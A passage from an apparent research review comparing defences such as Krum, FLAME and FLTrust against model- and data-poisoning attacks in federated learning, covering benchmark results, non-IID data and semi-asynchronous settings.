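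Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients on MNIST, using 5, 10 and 24 out of 50. Going from 5 to 24 lowered accuracy by about 35% under Krum, about 20% under FLAME, and only about 1% under FLTrust and DnC. Even 5 malicious clients make up 10% of the total, a hundred times the 2022 limit for data poisoning. The benchmark therefore shows which defences work against a severe attack, but it doesn't contradict the finding that a tiny share of attackers does little untargeted damage.

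They criticise the 2022 study for testing only model poisoning with few malicious clients. This is partly mistaken, because the study also tested label flipping and included up to 10% malicious clients. But they are right that it leaves open what happens when more than 10% of clients are malicious.

Almost every defence did worse against model poisoning when the clients' data differed. On non-IID MNIST data, only FLTrust kept average accuracy above 80% under both ways of training. Honest updates can also differ because of timing. In semi-asynchronous federated learning, the server combines the updates that have arrived without waiting for slow clients, so clients train from different versions of the global model. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes malicious updates harder to detect and that existing defences give a false sense of security in this setting.

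The benchmark doesn't include M-SimBA, FedZZ or any untargeted data poisoning, so it can't confirm or refute FedZZ's results. But its code is public and modular, so researchers could add M-SimBA and FedZZ and run them against a working version of FLTrust.
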